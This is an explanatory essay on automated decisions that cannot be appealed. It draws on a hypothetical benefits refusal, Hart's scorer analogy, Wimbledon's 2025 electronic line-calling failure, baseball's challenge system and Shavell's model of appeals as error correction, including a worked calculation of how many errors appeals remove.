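# Automated adjudication without appeal: what happens when a machine's verdicts are final

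## What it means for a machine's verdict to be final

Automated adjudication without appeal is the use of a computer system to issue rulings that bind particular people and that nobody can later change, either because the rules forbid it or because there is no practical way to do so. Governments use automated systems for welfare claims, visas and tax, and sports bodies use them to call balls in or out. Most of the results can be challenged, at least formally. *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture by a justice of the UK Supreme Court, cites a 2024 National Audit Office survey that found AI was not yet widespread in British government bodies, though 70% were piloting it or planning to use it. According to SCL's *Law Commission announces fourteenth programme of reform*, no specific legal framework governs automated decisions by the state in England and Wales. The New Zealand Law Commission's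 *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026) describes a similar gap in New Zealand.

### One refusal, from keyboard to pay packet

In a hypothetical case, Ruth Pell earns £1,045 a month and applies for a heating allowance that pays £90 a month to people who earn no more than £1,200. The agency has paid her provisionally for four months while it waits for her wage records. When they arrive, a clerk mistypes her monthly wage as £1,450. Either of them could easily correct the error if they saw it, but Pell is at work and the clerk has forty more records to enter.

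Overnight a program compares 1,450 with 1,200, refuses the claim and calculates a debt of £360. A programmer could change the rule, but the change would apply to every claimant. A supervisor could replace the result in Pell's record before the letters go out, but nothing in the record looks odd. On 3 March the agency emails a refusal. Pell has thirty days to ask the agency to reconsider. If it refuses again, she can go to a tribunal, and from there to a court on a point of law. She does nothing, and on 2 April she loses all of these options. From then on only the agency can reopen the case. In May the program orders her employer to deduct £60 a month from her wages. An official could still cancel that order, but none does, and the agency recovers the full £360 by the end of October.

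The stages resemble those for some real benefits. The Social Security Administration's *Subpart N—Determinations, Administrative Review Process, and Reopening of Determinations and Decisions* sets out the American sequence: an initial determination, a reconsideration, a hearing before an administrative law judge, a request to the Appeals Council, and then federal court. A claimant who misses a deadline loses access to the later steps, including court, unless she can show good cause for the delay.

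*Adjudication* means applying a rule to one person's case and issuing a ruling that changes what that person may have, do or keep, as the program did with Pell's claim. American law defines it more narrowly, covering only government agencies. The *Administrative Procedure Act*, in the National Archives' text, defines adjudication as an agency's process for formulating an "order", a term that excludes rule-making. A regulation that cut the income limit to £1,000 would bind Pell too, but it would not be adjudication, because it would not rule on her individual case.

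A ruling is *binding* when those it addresses must comply with it, even if it is wrong. It is *final* when no further step can change it. A ruling can bind without being final. Pell's refusal bound her on 3 March, when she could still challenge it by every available means. A ruling can also be final without being binding, as when a credit bureau closes its scores for the year and never revises them, but lenders remain free to ignore them.

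Decisions are strictly final less often than official language suggests. Under the Social Security Administration's rule *What is the effect of an initial determination?*, a determination is binding unless the person asks for reconsideration in time or the agency revises it. The agency's *Reopening and Revising Determinations and Decisions* allows it to reopen even a determination that is "otherwise final and binding". By that standard Pell's refusal was never quite final, though it was no longer in her control.

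American lawyers also use "final" in nearly the opposite sense. Hylas (2017), in *Final Agency Action in the Administrative Procedure Act*, explains that under that statute courts can review an agency's action only once it is final.

Two further properties, irreversibility and infallibility, depend on facts outside the case file. A ruling is *irreversible* when nobody can undo its effects. Pell's ruling is reversible even if it is final, because the agency could return her £360 as a gesture and leave the refusal on record. If a council demolishes a house while the owner's appeal is pending and the owner then wins, the order was not final but its effect is permanent. A decider is *infallible* if it cannot be wrong. A pocket calculator is nearly infallible on small sums, but its answers are not final, because anyone may check and reject them. The program that refused Pell was far from infallible,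 and she still had to pay.

### Ways to revisit a ruling

People often call any second look at a decision an appeal. At least six procedures have that name or a similar one, and they would have had quite different results for Pell.

| Procedure | Who starts it | What it could do for Pell |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal | Pell | A tribunal reads her payslips and grants the allowance |
| Override | An official inside the agency | The supervisor notices the figure and replaces the result |
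| Reconsideration | Pell or the agency | Another official at the agency decides the claim again |
| Judicial review | Pell, through a court | A judge quashes an unlawful refusal, and the agency decides again |
| Audit of the system | An auditor or regulator | The auditor finds many typing errors; her refusal stands until someone acts on the finding |
| Compensation | Pell, after the harm | She receives money, and the refusal stays on record |

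Strictly, an *appeal* is a second decision on the same case, requested by the affected person and made by someone with the power to change the first decision. The reviewer may be able to replace the result with her own (*substitution*) or only to send the case back for the original decider to decide again (*remittal*). Britain's Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals from a lower tribunal, has both powers. Under *Proceedings on appeal to Upper Tribunal*, a section of the statute that created it, if the tribunal finds that a decision rests on an error of law, it may leave the decision standing or set it aside. If it sets the decision aside, it must either remit the case or remake the decision.

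Reconsideration can amount to an appeal if the second official has power to change the result, but that official belongs to the body whose work is in question. An *override* is a change to the machine's result that an official inside the process makes without a request from the affected person. It matters which official has this power. In Australian aged care, a senior official called the System Governor can override automated decisions, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Guide to Aged Care Law*. But Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that assessors cannot override the algorithm that settles funding.

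Judicial review is the procedure most easily mistaken for an appeal. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judicial review*, a public guide for England and Wales, describes it as a challenge to how a body reached its decision. The court does not substitute its own view for the body's, and the body may lawfully reach the same result again. Sales lists the usual grounds: an unfair procedure, a step outside the decider's legal powers, or a result outside the range of reasonable responses. He adds that such cases ordinarily involve no oral evidence or order to disclose documents, because the court does not normally have to settle disputed facts. Pell's complaint is entirely about what she earns, which is a disputed fact.

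An audit can expose *correlated errors*, which a single appeal may miss. These errors recur in similar cases, or in several deciders at once, because they share a cause. If the programmer had entered the income limit as £1,020 instead of £1,200, the program would have wrongly refused every claimant who earned between the two figures. A single appeal might have corrected one of those refusals without anyone noticing the rest.

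### Four routes to an unreviewable verdict

A legislature can bar review with an ouster clause, a provision that keeps courts from examining a body's decisions. A private contract can do the same on a small scale, as when entrants in an online quiz for a cash prize accept terms that make the software's marking final. Courts tend to read such bars narrowly. In *R (on the application of Cart) v The Upper Tribunal* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held that judges could still review some "unappealable" decisions of that tribunal, but only where the case raised an important point of principle or practice or there was some other compelling reason. The court thought unrestricted review would waste resources. Parliament has since barred most review of the tribunal's refusals of permission to appeal, with exceptions that include bad faith and fundamental breaches of fair procedure.

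A bar can also arise without anyone drafting one. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, describes an Australian taxpayer who received a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive most of the interest on his tax debt. The tax office later told him that it had sent the letter in error and that he owed more. He went to court to make the office honor the letter, but on appeal a majority of the judges found that the office had made no decision at all. The same reasoning could hurt someone in Pell's position, because a person must show that a decision exists before challenging it. Sales expects British courts to face the question of whether an automated result is legally a "decision".

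In other cases a reviewer exists but lacks the power to change the result. A bank clerk may agree that the scoring program was wrong to refuse a customer's loan but be unable to approve it. Remittal, or sending the case back to the original decider, can leave a reviewer almost as powerless when that decider is a machine. *Designing for Contestation* (2021), which draws lessons for automated systems from Australian administrative law, asks whether an algorithmic review would simply produce the same decision. It would if the rule is fixed and the inputs are the same. If a tribunal sends Pell's claim back and the agency runs 1,450 through the program again, the program will refuse her again unless someone changes the input or the rule. Reviewers who can change the result may still seldom do so because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows that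 it is wrong. On Sales's account, oversight by an official can make an automated process lawful if the official has the authority and competence to change the decision, has considered all the relevant data, and has done more than make a token gesture.

The third obstacle, where review exists but the person cannot use it, is probably the most common. For example, a driver moves house, the penalty notice goes to her old address, and the time for objecting runs out before she hears of the fine. An *effective appeal* is one that a person can in practice learn of, afford, argue and win. *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020) stresses that people need to know both that a machine is deciding about them and that they have a right to challenge it. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), an analysis of policy submissions, adds that some people lack the ability or resources to contest a decision even when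 it affects them seriously. Arguing a case is hard without reasons for the decision, and Sales notes that British public bodies have no general duty to give any. A claimant who wants to challenge the program itself may need its code and an expert to explain it, which Sales expects to be slow and expensive. Few people would start that process over a £360 debt. Michigan's automated unemployment-fraud system is a well-known real case of appeals that existed mainly on paper.

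Finally, a verdict may take effect at once, so that reversing it later cannot undo the harm. Suppose a ticket barrier rejects a valid ticket and a guard opens the gate two minutes later, after the last train has left. The passenger is stranded overnight even though every formal safeguard worked. Courts deal with this danger by ordering a stay, which pauses enforcement during a challenge, but a stay helps only if there is time to ask for one. Otherwise, the only remedy left is compensation. If that is unavailable too, there is an *accountability gap*: a decision harms someone, and no person or body has to explain it, correct it or bear the consequences.

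### Fixed rules and learned models

Everything so far applies however simple or complex the machine is. The program that refused Pell, which compares two numbers, is a *rule-based* decider, meaning it follows conditions that people wrote down. A *learned* decider, or learned model, gets its method of sorting cases from a large body of past data. Sales uses "automated decision-making" for both, with a computerised decision tree as the simplest case. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which explains binding instructions to federal departments, also uses the term for both, including systems from fixed rules to neural networks. The Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* explains that this is because the directive regulates the automation of a type of decision, whatever the technology.

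The Canadian guide excludes systems that merely automate calculations or apply straightforward criteria from a law or regulation, such as a minimum age of 18. If Pell's income limit were set in a regulation, the program that refused her would probably fall outside the directive, on the ground that it replaces no human judgment. The exclusion sensibly spares departments paperwork, but it is a poor guide to who needs an appeal. A simple program with a wrong number in it can take someone's money just as a neural network can, and either way the person needs to know who can change the result, on what grounds, and how soon.

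Learned models add two difficulties. The first is that their reasons are hard to state. The agency could explain Pell's refusal in one line, "recorded income £1,450, limit £1,200", and she would spot the mistake. If a learned model scored her as a likely fraud, the agency might have no such line to give her because, as Sales explains, learning algorithms find their own patterns in the data and do not show how much each factor contributed. He distinguishes this intrinsic opacity from deliberate secrecy to protect intellectual property and from most people's inability to read code. Those two kinds of opacity also affect rule-based systems, so the contrast is less sharp than it first looks. Automation can also help, since designers can build in a full record of each decision for later reviewers. But a record of inputs and outputs does not give the reason for a decision, and explanations that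 officials write afterwards carry their own risk. British courts have been wary of human decision-makers who supply new reasons once a challenge has begun. Sales thinks the same concerns should apply to machines, although he would allow some latitude where a system cannot give reasons at the time.

The other difficulty is that a learned model's behaviour can change with an update. When programmers revise fixed rules, anyone who reads code can compare the old version with the new one, but retraining a model on fresh data may shift thousands of results without leaving a change that anyone could point to. The Canadian guide treats an upgrade to a system's analytical capabilities as a reason to reassess it, but not retraining that has no significant effect on how the system functions. Somebody has to judge what is significant, and a shift that is negligible on average can still reverse the outcome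 for an applicant near the threshold. A tribunal that hears an appeal in September against a refusal from March may find that the model has since changed, and unless the agency has kept the old version and the exact inputs, nobody can rerun the decision. *Contestable Black Boxes* proposes a partial remedy, which is to give every contestable system a formal specification that states unambiguously the constraints each of its parts must satisfy. A reviewer could then test a ruling against the specification even if the model's reasoning remained obscure, provided that somebody had managed to write down the constraints people care about.

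## Why a final verdict is not the same as a correct one

Even if Ruth Pell could not have challenged the agency's refusal, she would still have earned £1,045 a month and the limit would still have been £1,200, so the refusal would have been both final and wrong. Some legal theorists have doubted that a supreme court's ruling can be both. The court has the last word on what the law is, and once it has ruled, a complaint that it was wrong changes nobody's rights or duties. These theorists concluded that the law is whatever the courts say it is. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart answered them in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, the seventh chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), by comparing a court to the scorer of a game.

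### Hart's scorer

Suppose some people play a game without an official scorer. Each player keeps count by applying the scoring rule, and they usually agree. To settle the remaining disputes quickly, they appoint a scorer and add a rule that the scorer's rulings are final. From then on, a player's own count has no effect on the result, and in that sense the score is what the scorer says it is. But the scoring rule hasn't changed, and the scorer's duty is to apply it. If he records a run when the batsman never moved, whether through honest error, drink or malice, the run counts but the ruling is still wrong.

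Hart then describes a game he calls "scorer's discretion", whose only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. The scorer cannot make a mistake in this game, because there is nothing for him to get right. When players talk about the score, they can only guess what he will announce. In the ordinary game, a player who says "that was a run" is applying the same rule as the scorer, but without his authority. So one way to tell which game people are playing is to look at how they object to a ruling. If they can point to a rule and to what happened on the field, they are not playing scorer's discretion.

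Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, distinguished weak from strong discretion. As Shiner (2011) explains in *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, an official has one weak kind of discretion if no other official can review and reverse the decision, and strong discretion if no standard set by the relevant authority controls the decision. A sergeant whose lieutenant tells him to pick any five men for a patrol has strong discretion. A sergeant who must take the five most experienced men does not, and making his choice unreviewable would not give it to him. Shiner argues that strong discretion is a poor description of anything courts do, but the distinction is still useful for machines. If a legislature abolished appeals against the program that refused Pell, the income limit would remain in force.

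Finality can protect only a limited amount of error, however. Hart accepts that a game survives occasional bad rulings, which count as much as good ones. But if bad rulings become frequent, or the scorer rejects the scoring rule, either the players stop accepting his rulings or the game becomes "scorer's discretion". Hart does not say how many errors it takes. But an agency that wrongly refused a quarter of its claimants, and defended each refusal by saying that the program had issued it, would be running a different scheme from the one the legislature enacted.

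Hart also notes that a court's ruling can become a precedent for later cases, while a scorer's ruling affects only one game. Legally, a benefits program is like the scorer, because its refusals set no precedent. In practice, a fault in its code can affect as many cases as a bad precedent, even though no one argued for it.

### "Infallible only because we are final"

Justice Robert Jackson made a related remark eight years before Hart's book, in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Brown v. Allen* (1953). The Federal Judicial Center's account, *Brown v. Allen*, explains that the case combined three suits by four Black prisoners whom North Carolina had sentenced to death for violent crimes against white victims. All four claimed that racism had tainted the selection of their juries. Jackson agreed with the result but wrote separately, and he was uneasy about federal courts giving state convicts what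 amounted to a new trial.

Justice Robert Jackson observed in Brown v. Allen (1953) that whenever one court reviews another's decisions, it reverses a percentage of them. He attributed this to a difference in outlook between the two sets of judges and said that reversal does not prove the higher court does better justice. If there were a "super-Supreme Court", he argued, it would undo many of the Supreme Court's reversals of state courts. He concluded that the justices' power to decide last did not come from being infallible: "we are infallible only because we are final."

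Jackson used the word "infallible" ironically. He meant that nobody could reverse the Court, not that its decisions were right. His doubt that reversal improves justice makes sense only if a court's decision can be unjust. But his remark doesn't support adding more appeals, because by the same reasoning another layer of review might only replace one outlook with another.

The remark applies to statistics about automated decisions. If an agency announces that no tribunal has ever overturned its program's refusals, that may be because the program is excellent or because no tribunal can hear a challenge.

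*Brown v. Allen* itself includes a harsh example of verdicts becoming final without a finding that they were correct. Two of the prisoners completed their North Carolina appeal one day after the sixty-day deadline. The state's supreme court therefore refused to review the merits of their convictions and death sentences, although the delay had no bearing on whether officials had chosen the jury fairly. The U.S. Supreme Court held that failing to use an available state remedy, without some interference or incapacity to excuse it, also barred them from federal habeas corpus, the procedure by which a prisoner asks a court to examine whether the detention is lawful.

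### A machine in the scorer's place

When a machine replaces a scorer or umpire, its final verdict can still be wrong, even though the machine may seem to just report the facts. *Calling Balls and Strikes* (Tallarita, 2026) retells an old baseball story about three umpires. One says he calls pitches as he sees them, another says he calls them as they are, and the last says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." A camera system seems to be the perfect version of the umpire who calls them as they are. NHPR's *Nobody's Perfect* describes a similar theory, in which umpires are somewhat outdated measuring instruments and every bad call is a reason to demand better technology.

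Some philosophers think this leaves out what a call does. In 2010 the pitcher Armando Galarraga was one out away from a perfect game, in which no opposing batter reaches base, when the umpire Jim Joyce ruled a runner safe at first. Nearly everyone called the ruling a mistake. Griffioen, in *Why Jim Joyce Wasn't Wrong*, points out that this assumes the runner was safe or out regardless of the ruling, which is open to dispute. The rulebook partly supports her, because its definition of a strike includes the umpire's call as well as the path of the ball. According to Tallarita, it defines a strike as a legal pitch "when so called by the umpire" in any of seven circumstances, such as when part of the ball passes through the strike zone and the batter does not swing.

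Hart's distinction between finality and infallibility allows a ruling to be both final and wrong. Joyce's ruling made the runner officially safe, whether or not he had beaten the ball to the base. A ball-tracking system in tennis estimates where the ball landed and, if the rules make its output final, also settles who won the point. The estimate can be wrong even though the point stands. The sport's authorities could remove the difference between a final call and a correct one by redefining "out" to mean "shown as out by the tracker". The tracker's calls would then never be wrong, but the players would be playing a version of scorer's discretion.

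The estimate is less direct than it looks on television. In *You cannot be serious!* (2008), Collins and Evans describe how they understand Hawk-Eye, the best-known tracking system, to work. Several cameras film the ball, and a computer picks out the ball's pixels in each frame. It combines the views to calculate a series of positions in three dimensions, fits a path through them and draws that path on a model of the court. Because the cameras take a limited number of frames per second, the software has to fill in where the ball was between them. If a ball travels at 30 metres a second and a camera takes 100 frames a second, the ball moves 30 centimetres between frames and may well touch the ground in that gap.

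Collins and Evans worried that viewers would take the resulting animation to show "exactly what really happened". They distinguish systematic errors, which recur in the same direction and which engineers can sometimes correct, from random errors, which engineers cannot remove but whose typical size they can estimate. Suppose a tracker has no systematic error and its random errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 millimetres. If it places a ball 2 millimetres out, and nothing else is known about the shot, there is about a 25% chance that the ball touched the line. If it places the ball 10 millimetres out, the chance is less than one in 2,000. The animation looks equally sharp in both cases. Collins and Evans proposed adding confidence levels and "health warnings" to the pictures. They obtained little from the company and had to rely mostly on public material, and cameras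 have improved since 2008. The paper is therefore a weak guide to how large the errors are now, but the objection to a display without any margin of error applies whatever their size.

In a 2010 paper on the philosophy of umpiring, whose abstract appears on Cardiff University's *Hawk Eye Debate*, Harry Collins wrote that people used to defer to umpires partly because umpires had the best view. Television let viewers and commentators judge for themselves, so they could now question decisions on good grounds, and they often saw injustice being done. Collins argued that new technology should be used to maintain the justice of decisions, which he distinguished from accuracy, and that restrained use does this best.

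Cricket makes more allowance for tracking error than tennis does. If the tracker's estimate falls within a set margin of error, the umpire's original decision stands. Two nearly identical tracks can therefore produce opposite results, depending on what the umpire decided first. The tracks are only estimates, and two that look the same on screen may come from balls that took different paths. This weakens the complaint from some commentators that the opposite results are unfair.

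A fair objection to deferring to the umpire on close calls is that the machine may be more accurate even within its margin of error. On the figures above, a tracker that puts the ball 2 millimetres out is right three times in four, while a person watching a fast ball from several metres away may do little better than guess. On Collins's view the extra accuracy matters little, since neither the players nor the viewers could see an error of 2 millimetres and nobody would feel wronged by it. He may be right about a single point in a tennis match, but a claimant whom a program refuses by a margin of £2 would probably want the more accurate decider.

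### Centre Court, 6 July 2025

The Associated Press (2025) reports that from 2007 to 2024, players at Wimbledon could challenge a line call and have a review decide whether it was correct. Here, that counts as an appeal from a person to a machine. In 2025 the All England Club, which runs the tournament, ended the challenges and replaced its line judges with live electronic calling, in which a recorded voice announces that a ball is out. The machine had already made the final decision on challenged calls. It now made the initial calls too, and players could not appeal them.

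The system failed in a fourth-round match between Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova and Sonay Kartal. Pavlyuchenkova was serving at four games all in the first set, one point from winning the game, when Kartal hit a backhand that clearly landed long. The system did not call it out. Pavlyuchenkova stopped playing, and the chair umpire, Nico Helwerth, halted the match and made a phone call. He then announced that the system had been unable to track the point and ordered the players to replay it. Pavlyuchenkova lost the replayed point and then the game, but she won the match.

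The club first said that an operator had deactivated the system for that one point. The BBC's *'Human error'* reports that the club later found the tracking had been off on part of the server's side of the court for the whole game and had missed three balls. Helwerth, who did not know it was off, had called two of them out himself. His ignorance is understandable, because when a system makes a sound only for balls that are out, silence may mean either that the ball was in or that the tracking is off.

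The umpire had more power than he used. Under the rule the BBC quotes, the chair umpire makes the call if the electronic system fails to make one, and orders a replay only if he cannot tell whether the ball was in. The rule applies when a shot ends the point or a player stops play. Pavlyuchenkova said Helwerth told her after the match that he had seen the ball land out. If her account is right, he should have given her the point. The club maintained that he had followed the established process, and Kartal thought a replay was the fairest solution. Taylor Fritz, another player in the tournament, asked why the umpire was there if he was not going to call the ball.

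The rule that the BBC quotes applies only when the system makes no call, so it would not have given Helwerth that power if the system had been working but had put the ball in the wrong place. There were no challenges, and officials did not use video replays. Emma Raducanu and Jack Draper had complained about the system's accuracy earlier that week, but they could not ask anyone to change a call.

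The club told Sky Sports (*Wimbledon officials apologise to players after line-calling technology turned off*, 2025) that Hawk-Eye's operators could no longer switch off the ball tracking manually, so the same error could not happen again. It expressed full confidence in the technology's accuracy and blamed human error. But it also acknowledged that live calling depends on the operators, the review official and the technology working together. If so, an operator's failure is a failure of the system that issues the verdicts. The change also did not help players who believe that a working tracker has misplaced a ball.

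The club's apology is good evidence for Hart's side of the argument. If "out" at Wimbledon had meant only "called out by the system", Kartal's backhand would have been in, and the club would have had nothing to apologise for. But everyone involved, including the people who ran the system, judged the lack of a call by where the ball had landed.

### Baseball's challenges

Major League Baseball made the opposite choice and lets the umpire decide first. Heidelberg, in *You Can't Work the Robo Ref*, reports that teams can challenge an umpire's ball and strike calls from the 2026 season, with Hawk-Eye tracking the pitch. Before that, those calls were final. *The robot umpire*, a post on the legal blog Letters Blogatory, describes the rules as the league tried them in spring training. The umpire calls every pitch, and only the batter, pitcher or catcher may challenge a call, immediately and without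 help. The machine's ruling then confirms or replaces the umpire's call. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails.

The same post describes an earlier experiment in the independent Atlantic League, where umpires heard the computer's call through an earpiece and could override it.

| Competition | Who calls first | Who can seek a second look | Who has the last word |
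|---|---|---|---|
| Wimbledon, 2007–2024 | Line judge or chair umpire | The player | The electronic review |
| Wimbledon, 2025 | The tracker | Nobody | The tracker, or the chair umpire if it makes no call |
| Cricket, with ball tracking | The umpire | The players | The tracker, or the umpire within its margin of error |
| Baseball's challenge system | The umpire | Batter, pitcher or catcher | The tracker |
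| Atlantic League experiment | The computer | Nobody, but the umpire may override | The umpire |

Baseball's system leaves many wrong calls in place. Once a team has lost both challenges, the umpire's later calls against it are final however bad they are, and a player who saves a challenge for the ninth inning accepts some errors in the second. The limit is meant to make players reserve challenges for calls that matter and that they think they can win. Because players then contest only doubtful calls, the share of successful challenges is a poor measure of how often umpires err. Players could win half of their challenges even if umpires were right on well over 90% of pitches. A reversal also shows mainly that two deciders disagreed, as Jackson would have pointed out.

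A machine needs an exact strike zone to call strikes, and the rulebook does not quite supply one. The rules that Tallarita quotes put the top of the zone midway between the top of the batter's shoulders and the top of the uniform trousers, and the bottom at the hollow beneath the kneecap. Somebody has to turn those phrases into coordinates. Tallarita also argues that umpires do not call balls and strikes as the rules are written, and that the mismatch reflects a shared understanding of how people ought to play the game. In the blog post's example, the home team is losing 12–0 in the ninth inning and needs one more out to end the visitors' turn at bat. Its pitcher has just walked two batters, and a pitch that could be the third strike narrowly misses the corner of the plate. Most people would forgive an umpire who called it a strike.

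This complicates Hart's account, in which the game changes when the scorer abandons the rule. Tallarita fears that baseball will become a different game because a machine applies the rule too literally, though he cites another legal scholar, Ahmed Taha, for a sustained defence of calling strikes strictly by the rules. Before anyone can call a machine's ruling correct, someone has to decide whether the standard is the written rule or the customary one. Tennis largely avoids this difficulty because the line is painted on the court, but a benefits office may not. If its clerks have for years quietly allowed claims from people who were £3 over the limit, a program that refuses them is right by the regulation but wrong by the office's own practice. The people who commission the program should choose between those standards openly.

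### What sport has that a benefits office lacks

The case for final machine calls is strongest in tennis. The players need an answer at once, because every later point depends on the score. If a panel reversed a call the next morning, the players might have to resume the match from the middle of the first set. The tracker also treats both sides alike, so nobody could suspect it of favouring a British player in front of a British crowd, as Pavlyuchenkova suspected Helwerth of doing. The stakes are fairly low, since most wrong calls lose a player a single point, and Pavlyuchenkova recovered from hers. Finally, cameras can determine where the ball landed to within a few millimetres. Under those conditions, it seems reasonable to accept a small number of uncorrected errors so that a match finishes on time, and the club's chair told the BBC that the players had wanted the system.

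Welfare decisions rarely need that speed. Pell waited four months for a ruling, and another week to check her wage record would have done no harm. The stakes are also higher. The allowance was worth about 9% of her monthly wage, and she had to repay money she had already spent on heating.

Equal treatment carries over to welfare, but it is worth less there than in tennis. If a ball tracker's model of one baseline is slightly off, the error hurts both players in turn because they change ends. Claimants never trade places with the agency, so a mistyped income limit always hurts the same people, and overpaying one person does not make up for refusing another.

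Hawk-Eye films the ball itself, while the agency's program read only what a clerk had typed about Pell's wage. Pell's case therefore differs from tennis even on the condition that looks most secure, that the fact be measurable, as a wage is. In tennis, the opponent, the umpire and a television audience are also watching the ball, so a gross error is obvious within seconds. Only the agency could see the figure of £1,450 before the refusal went out. Other benefits depend on questions that no instrument can settle, such as whether someone with chronic pain could hold down a job.

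Criminal cases meet fewer of the conditions. A conviction can take away years of a person's freedom or, as in *Brown v. Allen*, their life, and the court can usually wait. The disputed facts often concern what someone intended or whether a witness is lying. Even football shows the danger of automating whatever is easiest to measure. Cardiff University's *Bad call* (2016) reports on a reanalysis of three Premier League seasons, which found goal-line technology irrelevant compared with the many wrong decisions on penalties, offsides and sendings-off. Those errors were so serious that different teams should have won the league.

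Speeding is probably the offence most like a line call. The penalty is usually modest, every driver faces the same limit, and a camera can measure a car's speed. But the photograph may not show who was driving, and taking time to find out doesn't hold up play as it would in a match.

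## What an appeal does, with a worked calculation

If Ruth Pell had appealed in time, a tribunal could have read her payslips, seen that she earned £1,045 a month and granted the allowance. Appeals are best known for correcting errors like this one, but they have three other functions. The first is to settle what a rule means. If the regulation limits "monthly earnings" without saying whether a Christmas bonus counts, the programmer has to guess, and the program applies that guess to everyone until the question is decided by a tribunal whose rulings set precedents.

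Appeals can also show the people who run a system where it fails. If thirty claimants from one office prove that somebody mistyped their wages, the agency has reason to check how that office enters wages. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, similarly argues that social media platforms could use reasoned decisions from outside reviewers to adjust the thresholds in their automated systems or to train moderators. The authors work for a body that hears such disputes and for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in this conclusion, though it is plausible.

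Finally, an appeal gives the loser a hearing. Somebody with power over the result has to consider what Pell says and answer her. She may value that even if she loses the appeal, and a reasoned answer will help her decide whether to go on to court. Some of these benefits can come without the others. An agency may learn more about its mistakes from a random audit than from appeals, but an audit gives nobody a hearing. A tribunal that reverses a refusal without giving reasons corrects the error but doesn't clarify the rule.

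### Shavell's model

An agency that wants fewer errors could spend its money on better first decisions, for instance by paying a second clerk to check every wage record. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, says the reason to have appeals instead is that the losing side has information about errors that the legal system lacks. Pell, for example, knows what she earns. If people with a wrong decision are more likely to appeal than people with a right one, errors will be more common among the appeals than among decisions in general, and the reviewer only has to examine those cases. This also explains why the losing side usually chooses which cases go to the higher tribunal, since the tribunal doesn't know where the errors are.

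The sorting depends on what an appeal costs and how likely it is to succeed. Suppose a tribunal reverses 90% of wrong refusals and 10% of right ones, and consider only Pell's £360 debt. An appeal is then worth £324 on average to someone in her position and £36 to someone who did earn too much. If the fee, time and trouble together cost £100, only the first person has a financial reason to appeal. At £10 both do, and at £400 neither does.

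In Shavell's model, the sorting can be so good that only people with legitimate grounds appeal. Edward Schwartz questioned this in *A Comment on The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*. Shavell replied in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process* (1996) that the criticisms depend on his assumption that appeal judges consider only what happened at trial and infer nothing from the decision to appeal. The assumption matters because if only people with good grounds appealed, a judge who knew this could reverse every decision without reviewing the case, and everybody would then appeal.

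In practice, people who get an unfavorable automated decision may not know whether the program was wrong, especially if a learned model made the decision and the agency can't give reasons for it.

Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, adds that the threat of appeal can improve decisions even when nobody appeals, because adjudicators who expect a reversal will try to avoid one. A program has no reputation to protect, so this effect can work only through the people who commission and maintain it, and only if reversals have bad consequences for them. Appeals could also make the initial decisions worse, since an agency might release a cheap, careless program if it expects the tribunal to catch the worst mistakes.

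### The calculation

Suppose a program issues 100,000 adverse decisions, of which 10,000 are wrong. Of the people with wrong decisions, 40% (4,000) appeal. Of the 90,000 people with correct decisions, 5% (4,500) appeal. The reviewer is right 90% of the time in both groups, so she corrects 3,600 of the 4,000 wrong decisions but also wrongly reverses 450 of the 4,500 correct ones. This leaves 10,000 − 3,600 + 450 = 6,850 errors.

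The table compares this result with three variations.

| Arrangement | Cases reviewed | Errors corrected | Errors created | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People get reasons, and a separate reviewer decides | 8,500 | 3,600 | 450 | 6,850 |
| People get no reasons, and 5% of each group appeal | 5,000 | 450 | 450 | 10,000 |
| The reviewer reruns the same program on the same data | 8,500 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
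| The separate reviewer checks every decision | 100,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

In the first arrangement, appeals remove nearly a third of the errors while the reviewer looks at fewer than one case in eleven. Most of the remaining errors affect the 6,000 people who had a good case but never appealed, so even a perfect reviewer could only bring the total down to 6,000. If the reviewer were no more accurate but 60% of the people with wrong decisions appealed, the total would fall to 5,050. An agency that can afford only one improvement might therefore do better to write clearer letters than to hire better reviewers.

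When people get no reasons, they can't tell a wrong refusal from a right one, so the appeals become a random sample of all the decisions. The reviewer then corrects 450 errors and creates 450 new ones, so for every person with a good case who gets their money, someone who wasn't entitled to it gets it too. The reviewer is as competent as before, but no longer has the information that claimants supplied by choosing whether to appeal.

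The reviewer and the program in this example are each right 90% of the time, so reviewing all 100,000 decisions does not reduce the number of errors. In general, if *w* is the share of appeals that concern wrong decisions and *r* is the reviewer's accuracy, each appeal removes *w* + *r* − 1 errors on average. In the first arrangement *w* is about 0.47, so each appeal removes about 0.37 of an error. Without reasons, *w* falls to 0.10 and the gain is zero. Appeals reduce errors only when *w* is larger than the share of reviews that go wrong.

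The formula can also be used to argue for finality. Suppose the program improves until only 1,000 of its 100,000 decisions are wrong, while the reviewer and the appeal rates stay the same. She now corrects 360 errors and creates 495, so the total rises from 1,000 to 1,135. Appeals to a less accurate reviewer can therefore make a good system worse, though how accurate people are when they overrule algorithms is a separate empirical question. Comparing totals also means treating both kinds of error as equally bad. A legislature may think that wrongly refusing someone a heating allowance is worse than wrongly paying one, and it would then accept some extra wrong payments to prevent wrong refusals.

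Rerunning the program fails in a different way. The appellants fill in forms and the agency sends 8,500 second letters, but every result stays the same, as it would even if all 10,000 people with wrong decisions appealed.

The calculation covers only adverse decisions. A claimant whom the program wrongly pays has no reason to appeal, so claimants' appeals correct only errors made against them. The agency would need an audit, or someone else with a right to object, to find the wrongful payments.

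### One fault, thousands of cases

The totals above assume that each error has a separate cause, as typing mistakes usually do. But errors can also be *correlated*, meaning that they share a cause. Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 wrong decisions occur because the program counts tax refunds as wages. Even if only one in a thousand of the people affected appealed, there would be six appeals, and the reviewer would almost certainly allow at least one. A single decision that explained the error could then lead the agency to the other 5,999 cases.

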